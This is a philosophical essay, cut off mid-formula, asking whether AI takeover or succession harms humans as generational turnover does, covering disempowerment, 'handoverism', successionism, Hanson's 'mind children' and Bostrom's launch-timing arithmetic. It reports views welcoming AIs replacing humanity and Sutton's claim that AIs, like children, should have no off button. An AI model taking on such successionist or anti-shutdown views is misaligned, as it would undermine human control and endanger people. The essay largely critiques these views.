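# Generational Replacement and AI Takeover: Is Being Succeeded by AI a Harm?

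## The comparison between human generations and AI succession

Generational turnover is the ordinary process in which people die and younger people take their place, inheriting their institutions and property. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026), which uses United Nations figures, projects about 63.6 million deaths and 132.5 million births in 2026. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* gives a world population of about 8.3 billion and a life expectancy of just under 74 years. The UN (2024) expects the population to be about 10.2 billion at the end of the century. Nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a hundred years, and other people will hold their offices and own their houses. If the past is any guide, those people will think some of our firmest convictions odd and a few of them wicked. Hardly anyone calls this turnover a catastrophe, though each death may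 be a grief to somebody.

AI succession would be a different sort of replacement, in which artificial intelligence systems (AIs) take humanity's place as the beings who run the world, whether or not any humans survive. Some writers argue that this would be generational turnover with unusual heirs, and that people who accept ordinary turnover have no good reason to dread AI succession. Their opponents think the similarity is superficial. People who build AI have taken both sides, which is one reason the press took up the question in 2025 and 2026.

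### What "AI takeover" can mean

An AI takeover is AIs gaining control of the world, by force or by peaceful and legal steps. The phrase covers several quite different events, so people can easily defend one and think they have defended another.

In the most familiar version of AI takeover, AIs kill people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" At the present rate, it would take about 130 years for as many people to die as are alive today. Killing everyone would cause that many deaths at once and leave no young people to inherit the world.

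People could also lose power without losing their lives. Suppose that companies find AI managers cheaper than human ones, that ministries come to rely on AI advice no official can check, and that each step is lawful and even sensible on its own. Humans might end up comfortable but unable to change anything important. Writers on AI call this disempowerment. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, has long predicted something like this. The Straits Times quotes his prediction that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would leave people "like pet Labradors".

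Handover differs from this drift because people choose it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should entrust its future to an all-powerful AI, which would make the final decisions from then on. Humans would survive the handover, and its supporters mostly expect them to live well. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, takes the blogger Scott Alexander as a leading example. Alexander wrote that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned (that it had the goals it ought to have), he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo objects that it is hard to say what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

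Lastly, humans might die out, through violence or by having too few children, and leave AIs as their successors. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AIs to replace humanity, and its more candid adherents accept that this would include human extinction.

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who opposes all such projects, thinks that even this list hides a distinction between two kinds of heir. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres writes that successionists would build new digital beings from scratch and let them displace us, while many others in Silicon Valley want the heirs to be transformed versions of themselves, merged with machines or copied into software. Some of this second group hold a "coexistence view", on which unmodified humans carry on alongside the new beings, and some a "replacement view", on which they do not. Torres argues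 that coexistence would soon turn into replacement, because the new beings would have no use for us and better uses for our resources. That inference seems too quick, since working people today support many retired people who consume resources and produce little. But the retired are the workers' parents and can vote, and it is an open question whether anything would protect humans living among posthumans in a similar way.

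### Two kinds of extinction and two views of loss

"Human extinction" is ambiguous too. The blog post *They might turn me into a Luddite at this rate* quotes Torres's definitions, which distinguish the main senses. Terminal extinction is the permanent end of our species. Final extinction is that end with no successors left behind. Torres adds normative extinction, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have, most obviously consciousness. If humans died out but thriving, conscious AIs carried on, that would be terminal extinction without final extinction. If the AIs felt nothing, many people would also call it normative extinction.

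In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres draws on these terms to argue that transhumanists (who want to remake the human species by technology) and longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future) use "humanity" in a wide sense that includes any suitable descendants. On this reading, when they warn against human extinction, they may not mind the loss of *Homo sapiens*. The point about the word is fair, and it is a good reason to ask anyone who promises to save "humanity" which sense they mean. The charge of indifference needs more support than Torres gives it. Their main evidence is the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy". But Ord was writing about humans being transformed, and someone can hope that the species will change without being content for it to be wiped out.

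How bad terminal but non-final extinction would be depends partly on whose losses count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Imagine that everyone now alive has a long and happy life, nobody has children, and AIs inherit the Earth. The children who were never conceived lose nothing, because they never exist. Someone who holds this view can object only on behalf of the people who lived through the change, some of whom may have strongly disliked it.

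On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. A world of ten billion humans with 50 units of well-being each has a total of 500 billion units, while a world of a hundred billion AIs with 40 units each has 4,000 billion. The AI world is therefore better on this view, with eight times as much well-being, although each life in it is worse.

The total view and a person-affecting view can both permit a gentle succession by happy AIs, though for different reasons. They differ on an Earth left empty, which is very bad on the total view but need not be bad at all on a person-affecting view if it comes about gently. They also differ on violence, because killing everyone is plainly worse for the people killed, but a holder of the total view has to consider what the killers would do with the planet afterwards. Derek Shiller, a philosopher quoted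 in Truthdig, argues along related lines that we should "engineer our extinction" so that artificial creatures with better lives can have the Earth's resources.

### From Samuel Butler to the "Worthy Successor"

The comparison is older than the electronic computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals or plants, that people were making their own successors, and that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Musk's Labrador comparison uses the same image more than 150 years later. In a serious tone, Butler proposed destroying every machine to prevent this.

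Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same prediction without alarm. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent machines as the offspring of human minds, who would work for us for a time and then, like grown children, leave to seek their fortunes while their aged parents faded away. In an article the following year, quoted by Truthdig, he "cheerfully" concluded that humanity had entered its final hundred years. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in a 1994 essay for *Scientific American* that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children. He expected this to happen partly through people replacing their own bodies and brains piece by piece, so the successors he described fall somewhere between the two kinds that Torres distinguishes.

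Since then the economist Robin Hanson has pressed the comparison hardest, using "descendant" broadly enough to cover anything that inherits features from an earlier thing that caused it. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award (the highest award in computer science) in 2025, has made it most plainly. He says that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it. Sutton likened AIs to children whom no parent would want to fit with an off button when he spoke to David A. Price, whose Wall Street Journal essay on such figures is excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping humanity out. Sutton answered that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA", and that it would be OK if we really were holding the universe back. He was giving a condition under which he would accept our end, and he did not tell Price that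 the condition holds.

Other well-known supporters of succession do not compare it to generational replacement. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, spoke of digital life as the next step in "cosmic evolution", and in 2015 accused Musk of "speciesism" (giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species). In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. He has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The movement has been inconsistent on this, since, as Truthdig notes, one issue of its newsletter lists human flourishing among its core values, while another denies that the movement is centred on humans.

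In September 2025 some of these people met at the New York Academy of Sciences for an invitation-only symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did Sigal Samuel, who reported on the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to be carrying it. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could carry it further. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella said that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree. Afterwards a researcher from one of the large AI companies told Samuel that he did not mind if humans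 failed to survive, since AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, so her report doesn't show how senior the others were or how many of them would go as far as that researcher. She also found transhumanists there who hope to keep some version of humanity going. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price that believers are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier had also heard people at AI conferences say that those who have children become too attached to the human species. That view fits poorly with the requests of Moravec and Sutton, who belong to the same circles, that we think of AIs as a parent would.

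Some of the evidence that successionism has spread is thin. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, opens with a *New York Times* interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for some time over whether he would prefer the human race to endure. But Thiel then said yes and talked about people transforming themselves. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, recounts that many readers thought Musk was welcoming our replacement. That is a natural reading, but Musk did not say what would happen to humans afterward.

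### The handover dispute of November 2026

By late 2026, the public debate had shifted from human extinction to handing authority over to AI. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and often should, pass authority to superintelligent systems. They reason from self-driving cars that people ought to drive less once statistics show that the software is safer. Similarly, they argue, once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters, refusing to let it take charge becomes irrational or even unethical.

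Rivals objected publicly. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he insisted AI stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". In February, however, as Mills notes, he had told the *New York Times* that where lives and safety are at stake "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The two statements are compatible, since a society can let software drive its ambulances without letting it choose the government. But they leave open how many such tasks a society can hand to AI before self-government becomes a formality.

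Outside observers disagreed about the denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it consistent with Amodei's earlier public remarks and thought the Axios framing uncharitable at best. He objected instead that every plan he knows of, other than not building superintelligence, either leads to handover or is at least as bad. Williams did not believe the denial and cited more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Williams also repeated Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. That figure deserves caution because Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when her essay came out.

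The argument from self-driving cars often appears alongside the argument from generations, but it depends on AI being more competent than humans. Parents leave the world to their children because parents die, whether or not the children have proved better at running it. Most parents would think it monstrous to make that inheritance depend on a test.

### The argument in seven premises

Someone who wants to rest AI succession on the comparison with generations needs something like the following argument.

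1. Turnover is no harm beyond the deaths in it, and the people whom AIs displace need fare no worse than the people whom the young displace.
2. AIs would be our descendants.
3. Their values would differ from ours no more than the values of distant human descendants would.
4. No generation is entitled to fix the values of its successors.
5. The handover can be as peaceful and as willing as inheritance.
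6. The successors' lives would be worth as much as human lives.
7. Nothing else of value ends with humankind.

Therefore AI succession is no more a harm than generational turnover.

This argument is a reconstruction, and few authors hold every premise. Moravec and Minsky rely on the premise that AIs would be our descendants. Page's charge of speciesism concerns the worth of the successors' lives, and Shiller could make his case without deciding whether artificial creatures are our children. Sutton uses the example of an off button to deny that we are entitled to control what our successors want. Alexander cannot agree, because the successor he has in mind is fully aligned before it takes charge, which means the previous generation has fixed its values, or at least inspected and approved them. The successionists whom Samuel describes think it is wrong even to try to align AI, so they disagree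 with Alexander's side about a central premise, although the two groups look the most alike from outside.

The argument is that if succession resembles generational turnover in every respect that matters, and turnover is acceptable, then succession is acceptable too. A critic therefore needs to find only one relevant difference. Violence is a clear example. A takeover that begins with mass killing is neither peaceful nor willing, and its victims fare far worse than the old do when the young replace them, so the argument can at most cover disempowerment, handover and a gradual dying out. Which of the other premises a defender can give up depends on their view of loss. Someone who holds the total view loses little by giving up descent, as long as the successors live well. Someone with a person-affecting view may not care how well the successors live, and will focus almost entirely on the first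 and fifth premises.

The conclusion is also only that AI succession is no better or worse than generational turnover, which leaves open how bad turnover is. A reader who thinks that each of this year's 63.6 million deaths is a serious loss, and that we have just grown used to them, could accept all seven premises and conclude that both turnover and succession are terrible.

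## Whether the people who are replaced are harmed

The first premise is that generational turnover does people no harm beyond their deaths, and that people displaced by AIs need not fare worse than people displaced by the young. Whether either claim is true depends on what counts as harm.

The usual starting point is the comparative account, on which an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been. A broken leg harms a footballer because she would otherwise be playing on Saturday, and it harms her more if it ends her career than if it keeps her out for a month. Death is an awkward case, because the dead do not feel worse than they would otherwise have felt. Epicurus concluded that death is nothing to us, since it has not come while we exist and we no longer exist once it has. Most philosophers who disagree with him hold some form of the deprivation account,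 which Thomas Nagel defended in 1970. On this account, death is bad for a person because of the good life it takes away. GeoRank's *Life expectancy*, which uses the UN's tables for 2026, gives someone aged 30 another 48 years on average, so a fatal accident at 30 typically takes away about that many. A death at 97 takes away much less, and one that cuts short only agony may take away nothing good.

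An Epicurean would have to say that a takeover which killed everyone painlessly and without warning harmed nobody. Most people will think this counts against the Epicurean view.

The deprivation account largely supports the premise about ordinary turnover. An old woman dying of heart failure loses the good years she would have had with a healthy heart, but the arrival of young people did not cause that loss. Without them, she would have died at the same age, or sooner because there would have been too few nurses. Young people do take some things from the old, such as jobs and influence, and someone pushed out by younger colleagues at 60 may well be worse off. But such losses are mostly small compared with death, and the people who suffer them usually benefited in the same way when someone else retired.

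### People who are never born

On both accounts, harm requires a person who would otherwise have been better off, so it follows, as on person-affecting views, that children who are never conceived lose nothing. Derek Parfit's non-identity problem is a related puzzle about people who do exist. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Any large change in society alters who meets whom and when, and after a few generations nearly everyone alive owes their existence to it. Suppose that humans hand control to AIs in 2040, and that the people born in 2150 lead comfortable but powerless lives. They may resent the handover, but without it other people would have lived in their place. As long as their lives are worth living, the handover has not left them worse off, so on the comparative account it has not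 harmed them.

That seems to excuse the people of 2040 too easily. Parfit himself thought that one outcome can be worse than another even if it is worse for nobody. Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman have argued instead that harm need not be comparative, so putting someone in a bad enough state, such as severe pain, harms them even if they would otherwise not have existed. On their view, the humans of 2150 might be harmed if powerlessness is a bad enough state, but children who never exist cannot be, since they are not in any state. Anyone who thinks it would be terrible for humanity to die out therefore needs a reason other than harm to the people who would have been born.

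### Three ways of being replaced, counted in years

A rough calculation shows that the years of life people lose depend heavily on how they are replaced. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute, gives a world population of 8.30 billion for 2026 and a life expectancy of 73.8 years. Statistics Times puts the median age at 31.1. The years of life lost in an event are the number of people it affects, multiplied by the gap between the age they could have expected to reach and the age at which they die.

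In ordinary turnover that gap averages zero. Life expectancy is an average of ages at death, so the sum is 8.30 billion × (73.8 − 73.8) = 0. A sum of zero is consistent with a great deal of grief, because a girl who dies at four loses about seventy years, and people who live to 95 offset her loss in the average. But the zero reflects the fact that turnover adds no early deaths to those that disease and accidents would have caused anyway.

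Now suppose that the last baby is born today. AIs gradually take over the farms, hospitals and ministries, and they look after people as well as people do now. Everyone lives as long as they otherwise would have, so the sum is again 8.30 billion × (73.8 − 73.8) = 0. The last human dies after about 120 years, and the AIs remain.

If AIs killed everyone today, the median victim would be 31.1 years old, and the total loss would be 8.30 billion × (73.8 − 31.1), or about 354 billion years of life. The true figure is probably somewhat higher because, as Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* explains, people who have survived childhood can expect to live past the life expectancy at birth. Using GeoRank's figure of 48 remaining years for everyone would give 398 billion, which is too high because the average person is about 34, a little older than the median. A fair estimate is between 350 and 400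 billion years, not counting the terror the victims would feel.

So premise 1 is far from true for a violent takeover, but by this measure it is entirely true for a world that stops having children. But people can lose more than years of life. About 2.7 billion people are now under 20, based on the age groups listed by Statistics Times, and few of them have children yet. If they all freely chose not to have any, most might be no worse off. If the AIs made them sterile, or made family life so unrewarding that hardly anyone tried it, many would miss out on what their parents considered the best thing in their own lives.

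The last people would also have to live without a future to work for. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, working from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which the human race has become infertile, argues that many activities would lose their point for us if we knew that nobody was coming after. It is easy to see why someone might give up on a cure for a slow disease, or on teaching a language that only the old speak. David Benatar, who thinks it is wrong to have children at all, worries enough about the final generation to consider allowing some births so that the numbers fall gradually. AI heirs might make a difference here, because a scientist could leave her results to them, and whether this consoled her would depend on whether she saw them as colleagues or as the people who bought the house. Nobody has lived in such a world, so all of this is guesswork. (It also leaves aside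 any interest people have in humanity's continuing that does not depend on how they feel.)

If people stopped having children, the harm could be great even if nobody died early, because a modest loss of this kind would add up. Suppose, for illustration, that childlessness and the lack of a future made each remaining year a tenth less good. A tenth of the 354 billion remaining years is about 35 billion years' worth of life, which is as much as would be lost by killing 830 million people of median age.

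### Dying out and being gone

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and classifies philosophical positions by how they judge that state. Nearly everyone agrees that suffering and early death would make the process bad. What Torres calls equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process that causes it. Further-loss views hold that the absence of humanity is a second and often much larger evil, because happy lives would go unlived, or because science and music would end. Pro-extinctionist views hold that it would be better if humanity no longer existed, although nearly all their defenders condemn killing people to bring this about.

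Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that argues against procreation so persuasively that everyone freely stops having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist would say that nothing bad has happened. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, a further-loss theorist, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Benatar would presumably welcome the extinction. If the AI killed everyone instead, equivalence theorists, further-loss theorists and Benatar would all condemn it, but many further-loss theorists would consider the extinction itself even worse than the 8.3 billion deaths.

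Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and warns against thinking it makes light of a massacre. In most disasters, people can comfort each other with the thought that it isn't the end of the world. If they knew that it was, they might suffer in ways that no survivor of an ordinary catastrophe has.

Premise 1 concerns only harm to the people who are replaced, which is all an equivalence theorist wants to know about. A further-loss theorist can fully accept the premise for the childless world and still call that world a disaster. Those who use "humanity" in the wide sense that Torres criticises would not call it a disaster if the heirs were suitable.

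### The argument that everyone now alive will die anyway

Defenders of succession sometimes point out that everyone now alive will be dead in 120 years or so, whatever happens with AI. A takeover can therefore seem only to bring forward something that would have happened anyway.

The fact that everyone eventually dies doesn't make killing harmless, or no murder would ever have harmed its victim. On the deprivation account, killing harms people by taking the years they would otherwise have lived. For a person of median age, that is about 43 years, well over half of a normal life. The inevitability of death only limits how much a killer can take. The same people will be dead in 2150 whether AIs kill them, outlive them, or never take over, but these outcomes differ in how long they live and what happens to them before then.

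The argument has some force when death is very near. If an asteroid were certain to destroy the Earth on Tuesday, AIs that killed everyone on Monday would deprive each person of only one day of life. That harm would be small, but the killing could still be a grave wrong, as it is when somebody poisons a patient who has a week to live.

### When AI could cure ageing

So far the baseline has been an ordinary life that ends at about 74. But an AI that could run the world might also be able to stop people ageing, and then the life a person "would otherwise have had" could be far longer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did as much as anyone to make extinction by AI a respectable subject, had long stressed the interests of people in the far future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he took the possibility of much longer lives seriously and asked when to launch superintelligence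 if only the interests of people now alive count. His conclusions startled many readers.

He prefers to compare AI development to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He answers the slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence everyone dies by saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because about 170,000 people already die every day.

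His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left (life expectancy minus median age, rounded). If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, so people live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance of failure. This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

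Nobody should carry that figure away without its assumptions, as this table of variations shows.

| Assumption | Working | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Success gives 1,400 years | 1 − 40/1,400 | 97.1% |
| Success gives 1,400 years, each twice as good | 1 − 40/2,800 | 98.6% |
| Success gives only 60 years | 1 − 40/60 | 33.3% |
| Success gives 1,400 years, and people discount the future by 3% a year | 1 − 18.2/32.6 | about 44% |
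| Other medicine has already given people 1,400 years, and success makes life no better | 1 − 1,400/1,400 | 0% |

Discounting at 3 per cent means caring slightly less about each future year than about the one before it. This shrinks 40 expected years to the equivalent of 18.2, and 1,400 to only 32.6, so the years to be gained no longer vastly outnumber the years at risk. The 44 per cent comes from putting Bostrom's figures into his formula. It agrees with his tables, which show that if safety research is making no progress, someone who discounts at this rate should launch at a 20 per cent risk but never at 50 per cent.

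Waiting is usually an option too, and it is worthwhile if research is making the launch safer. For each year of delay, the average person has roughly a one-in-forty chance of dying first. With no discounting, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is over nine years. These delays become moderately longer if people value an extra decade less when they already have centuries. Bostrom allows for this because few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The delays would be much longer on what he calls the "full cup" view, that life beyond about 70 adds little. He rejects that view, arguing that people tire of old age because of its illnesses and losses. He recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching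 the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it in full.

Measured against a life of 1,400 years, ordinary turnover loses 8.30 billion × (1,400 − 40), or about 11.3 trillion, years of life. Killing everyone today would lose 8.30 billion × 1,400, or about 11.6 trillion, which is only 3 per cent more. So if a cure for ageing really is within reach, premise 1 is almost true, but few of its defenders will welcome the reason, which is that letting the generations pass as usual has become nearly as bad as a massacre.

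### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI who favours faster development, complained that critics had focused on the highest figure, which comes only from the simplest model. His complaint is fair, but several of the objections also apply to the elaborate models.

In the discussion beneath *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for family can favour either delay or speed, since the old may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren while the young may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents. This answers the point about living relatives but not the wish that the world should go on, which Bostrom set aside for a later analysis. Even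 a weak wish of that kind can matter. Another reader rebuilt the basic model and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for about a thousand years.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thought the exclusive focus on existing people indefensible. He asked what the same reasoning would have meant for earlier generations. They would have had to stake everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he was working out one part of a larger view, and that he does not hold that part on its own. Still, Habryka's question shows that generations have been able to succeed one another because earlier ones did not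 gamble the world on living for ever.

A commenter called cousin_it noted that the model includes only two outcomes, long life and sudden death, and leaves out the possibility that AI serving a few powerful people would keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including that outcome would sharply lower the tolerable risk, because a chance of 1,400 miserable years can cancel out an equal chance of 1,400 good ones.

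A risk can also be worth taking and still end in harm. A patient who dies during a sensible operation loses whatever time she had left, and the comparative account counts that loss even if the odds favoured surgery. The patient did at least agree to the operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom does not mention consent, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk with AI. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000, though neither he nor Bostrom offers a survey on whether they would.

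Barnett concludes from this way of counting that pausing AI development would itself gravely harm people. He argues that if he had cancer and somebody stopped the development of a cure, that person would have harmed him. A critic replied that the patient has only missed a benefit, and could hardly sue a scientist who retired the year before she would have found the cure. Barnett answered that a government that blocks research by force differs from a scientist who merely stops. Most people will agree, but the comparative account cannot explain why, because the patient is equally worse off either way. If missing a cure is always a harm, everyone who chose law over medicine has harmed the sick. If it isn't always a harm, a pause may still be a serious mistake, but it isn't in the same class as a takeover that kills people. Barnett grants that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being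 low.

None of this arithmetic supports replacing people with AI. In Bostrom's good outcome, the 8.3 billion people now alive stay healthy for centuries, and he counts the outcome in which they disappear as a total loss. His figures would support AI succession only if the AIs that took over running the world also kept those people alive for another 1,400 years.

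## Whether AIs would be our descendants

Premise 2 is that AIs would be our descendants. This matters because most people would rather leave the world to their children than to strangers. If the premise is right, people who dread AI succession are treating their own heirs as invaders. Hanson thinks Moravec's phrase "mind children," which readers could take as a figure of speech, is literally true, and he supports this view with a theory of descent.

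Hanson sets out the theory in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* and in a post on his blog, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* It starts from natural selection in general. If things of some kind tend to cause later things that resemble them and share that tendency, things of that kind will spread wherever they can. Hanson calls the later things descendants of the earlier ones. DNA is one way of producing the resemblance, but there can be others. In the interview *robin hanson on cultural evolution*, he points out that biologists worked out the role of DNA only in the century after Darwin.

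Descent can also be cultural, since people copy one another's tools, manners and beliefs. Hanson uses "genes" for whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. (In his blog post he says "many hundreds of thousands of years", so the date is loose.) He argues that AIs are our descendants because they are now inheriting that culture. He thinks people are giving AIs a tendency to value such things as friendship, music, law and liberty, because they want AIs to fit into human life, and that AIs will tend to pass these values on when they build better AIs.

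Finally, Hanson argues that evolved creatures are indulgent towards even very different descendants but wary of rivals who live alongside them, including similar ones. Advanced AIs do not exist yet, so in his view they cannot be rivals, and an instinct to fight them for being strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake". He was still writing on this theme in September 2026, in a post called "Don't Other AIs".

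### Pebbles, viruses and novels

Hanson accepts that a definition this broad includes some odd descendants. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, those pebbles are your descendants, though poor ones, because they share hardly any features with you and friction soon stops them. A computer virus that copies itself is a better descendant, especially if the copies can vary, since a lineage that can change is more likely to last. A novel resembles its author in some ways and may lead other people to write similar novels, so both the later novels and the people who write them count as descendants, although novels rely on people to reproduce far more than people rely on novels.

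Nearly anything can be a descendant, so Hanson has to rank them. He proposes that we most indulge those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem most likely to reproduce and spread in many different circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs will do very well by these standards, but he argues almost entirely from inheritance, saying that AIs are taking in as much of our culture as they can. People who fear a takeover worry that AIs would harm our other descendants, and AIs that killed everyone would fail that standard completely. Present systems need our support because they depend on human engineers and power stations, but AIs able to run the world might need nothing from us, which by Hanson's own standard would weaken their claim to be indulged.

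His definition counts a thing's future versions among its descendants, so a 40-year-old woman's closest descendant is herself at 41. It follows, though he does not say so, that indulging our descendants would begin with looking after the people already here, and that anyone who let AIs push them aside would be favouring distant descendants over close ones.

### Leaving Earth

Hanson supports his view of rivalry with an analogy to space settlement. Before the first settlers have left Earth, someone argues that nobody should be allowed to go, because space is so much bigger that space people will one day dominate and might kill everyone at home. Hanson thinks this is an obvious mistake. Once both groups exist, it can make sense to back your own side, but until then there are no sides, only people whose descendants may live in either place. He likewise sees human minds as one kind in a vast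 range of possible minds, and AIs as the descendants who will spread out into that range.

The analogy works well against someone who merely dislikes strangeness, but less well against someone who worries that their own descendants will be left out. Hanson allows that people who expect their own descendants to be poorly suited to space might have some reason to object. Few families need to fear that, since most could send a daughter. But no human baby can grow up to be a non-human mind, so if "descendant" means biological offspring, Hanson's exception applies to everyone in the AI case. Only readers who already count AIs among their descendants will find the two cases alike.

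The point about timing is also doubtful. A baker may refuse to train someone who plans to open a shop across the road, and it would be odd to say that this person becomes a competitor only when the shop opens.

### One word in two senses

Many readers think Hanson is playing with words when he calls AIs our descendants. One commenter on *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objected that biologists nearly always use "descendant" to mean biological offspring. Another reader complained that stretching the word to cover AIs gives nobody a reason to care about them. Hanson replies that he is using a technical term from the general theory of selection in its literal sense. His reply is fair up to a point, since linguists also say that French descends from Latin without meaning biological reproduction.

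Problems arise when people apply feelings about one sense of "descendant" to the other. People who would give up a great deal for their descendants usually mean their children and grandchildren. French descends from Latin, but a Roman who loved Latin had no duty to help it become French. In Hanson's sense even the pebbles qualify, so being a descendant cannot by itself be a reason for anyone to make sacrifices. The reasons must come from the features in his ranking, which we could ask about without using the word "descendant". Premise 2 is true only in the wide sense, but most of its emotional force comes from the narrow one.

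### When genes and culture compete

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on the blog On Memetics, accepts that culture evolves but rejects Hanson's conclusion. It argues that he confuses genes with memes, which are pieces of culture, such as tunes or beliefs, that spread by copying. A human being carries many lines of inheritance, each with its own generations, so whether AIs would be our descendants depends on which line we mean. They would probably inherit our memes, but not our DNA unless somebody took considerable trouble to preserve it. If AIs replaced us, the cultural line might flourish while the genetic line ended. Someone who objects because the genetic line would end is therefore not making an evolutionary mistake. The post adds that, under Hanson's classification, the gut bacteria we excrete are also our descendants, yet nobody thinks we should put them ahead of our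 children.

A companion post argues that the two lines are already competing, because people cannot spend the same time and money on babies and on learning or spreading ideas. When people lived in small groups and learned mostly from relatives, an idea that kept them from having children tended to die out with them. Now that most ideas come from outside the family, an idea can spread even if the people who hold it have few children. The post attributes the vast majority of the modern fall in birth rates to this process. The mechanism is plausible, but a short sketch can't establish that its effect is that large. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, grew by taking in converts and orphans. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful now.

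Hanson could reply that people often put culture ahead of passing on their genes, and do not seem foolish for it. Priests give up having children for their faith, and plenty of couples stop at two because they have other things to do. He calls DNA a temporary way of encoding behaviour. If doctors could replace it with a sturdier molecule and our children were otherwise the same, few parents would mind. So genetic descent should have no special weight in deciding what we ought to want.

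But the Shakers also show a limit on this competition. Until now, every culture has needed human carriers, and one that used up all its people disappeared with them. AIs could carry a culture without us, so it could prosper even after the people who made it were gone.

### What natural selection favours

Hanson writes that natural selection "does not approve" of people who favour their own generation over later ones. But selection is only a process in which some things leave more copies than others, and knowing which habits spread does not tell anyone which habits are good. Nor do people simply want what selection favours. If they did, many more men would donate sperm. The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* helps to explain why they don't. Nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, so evolution could hardly have built us to pursue reproductive success as such.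 Instead, it gave us many separate desires that used to lead to reproductive success, and we act on those.

Anyone who did want guidance from selection would have to decide which kind to follow. For genes there is a formula, Hamilton's rule, on which selection favours helping a relative when

*c* < *r* × *b*

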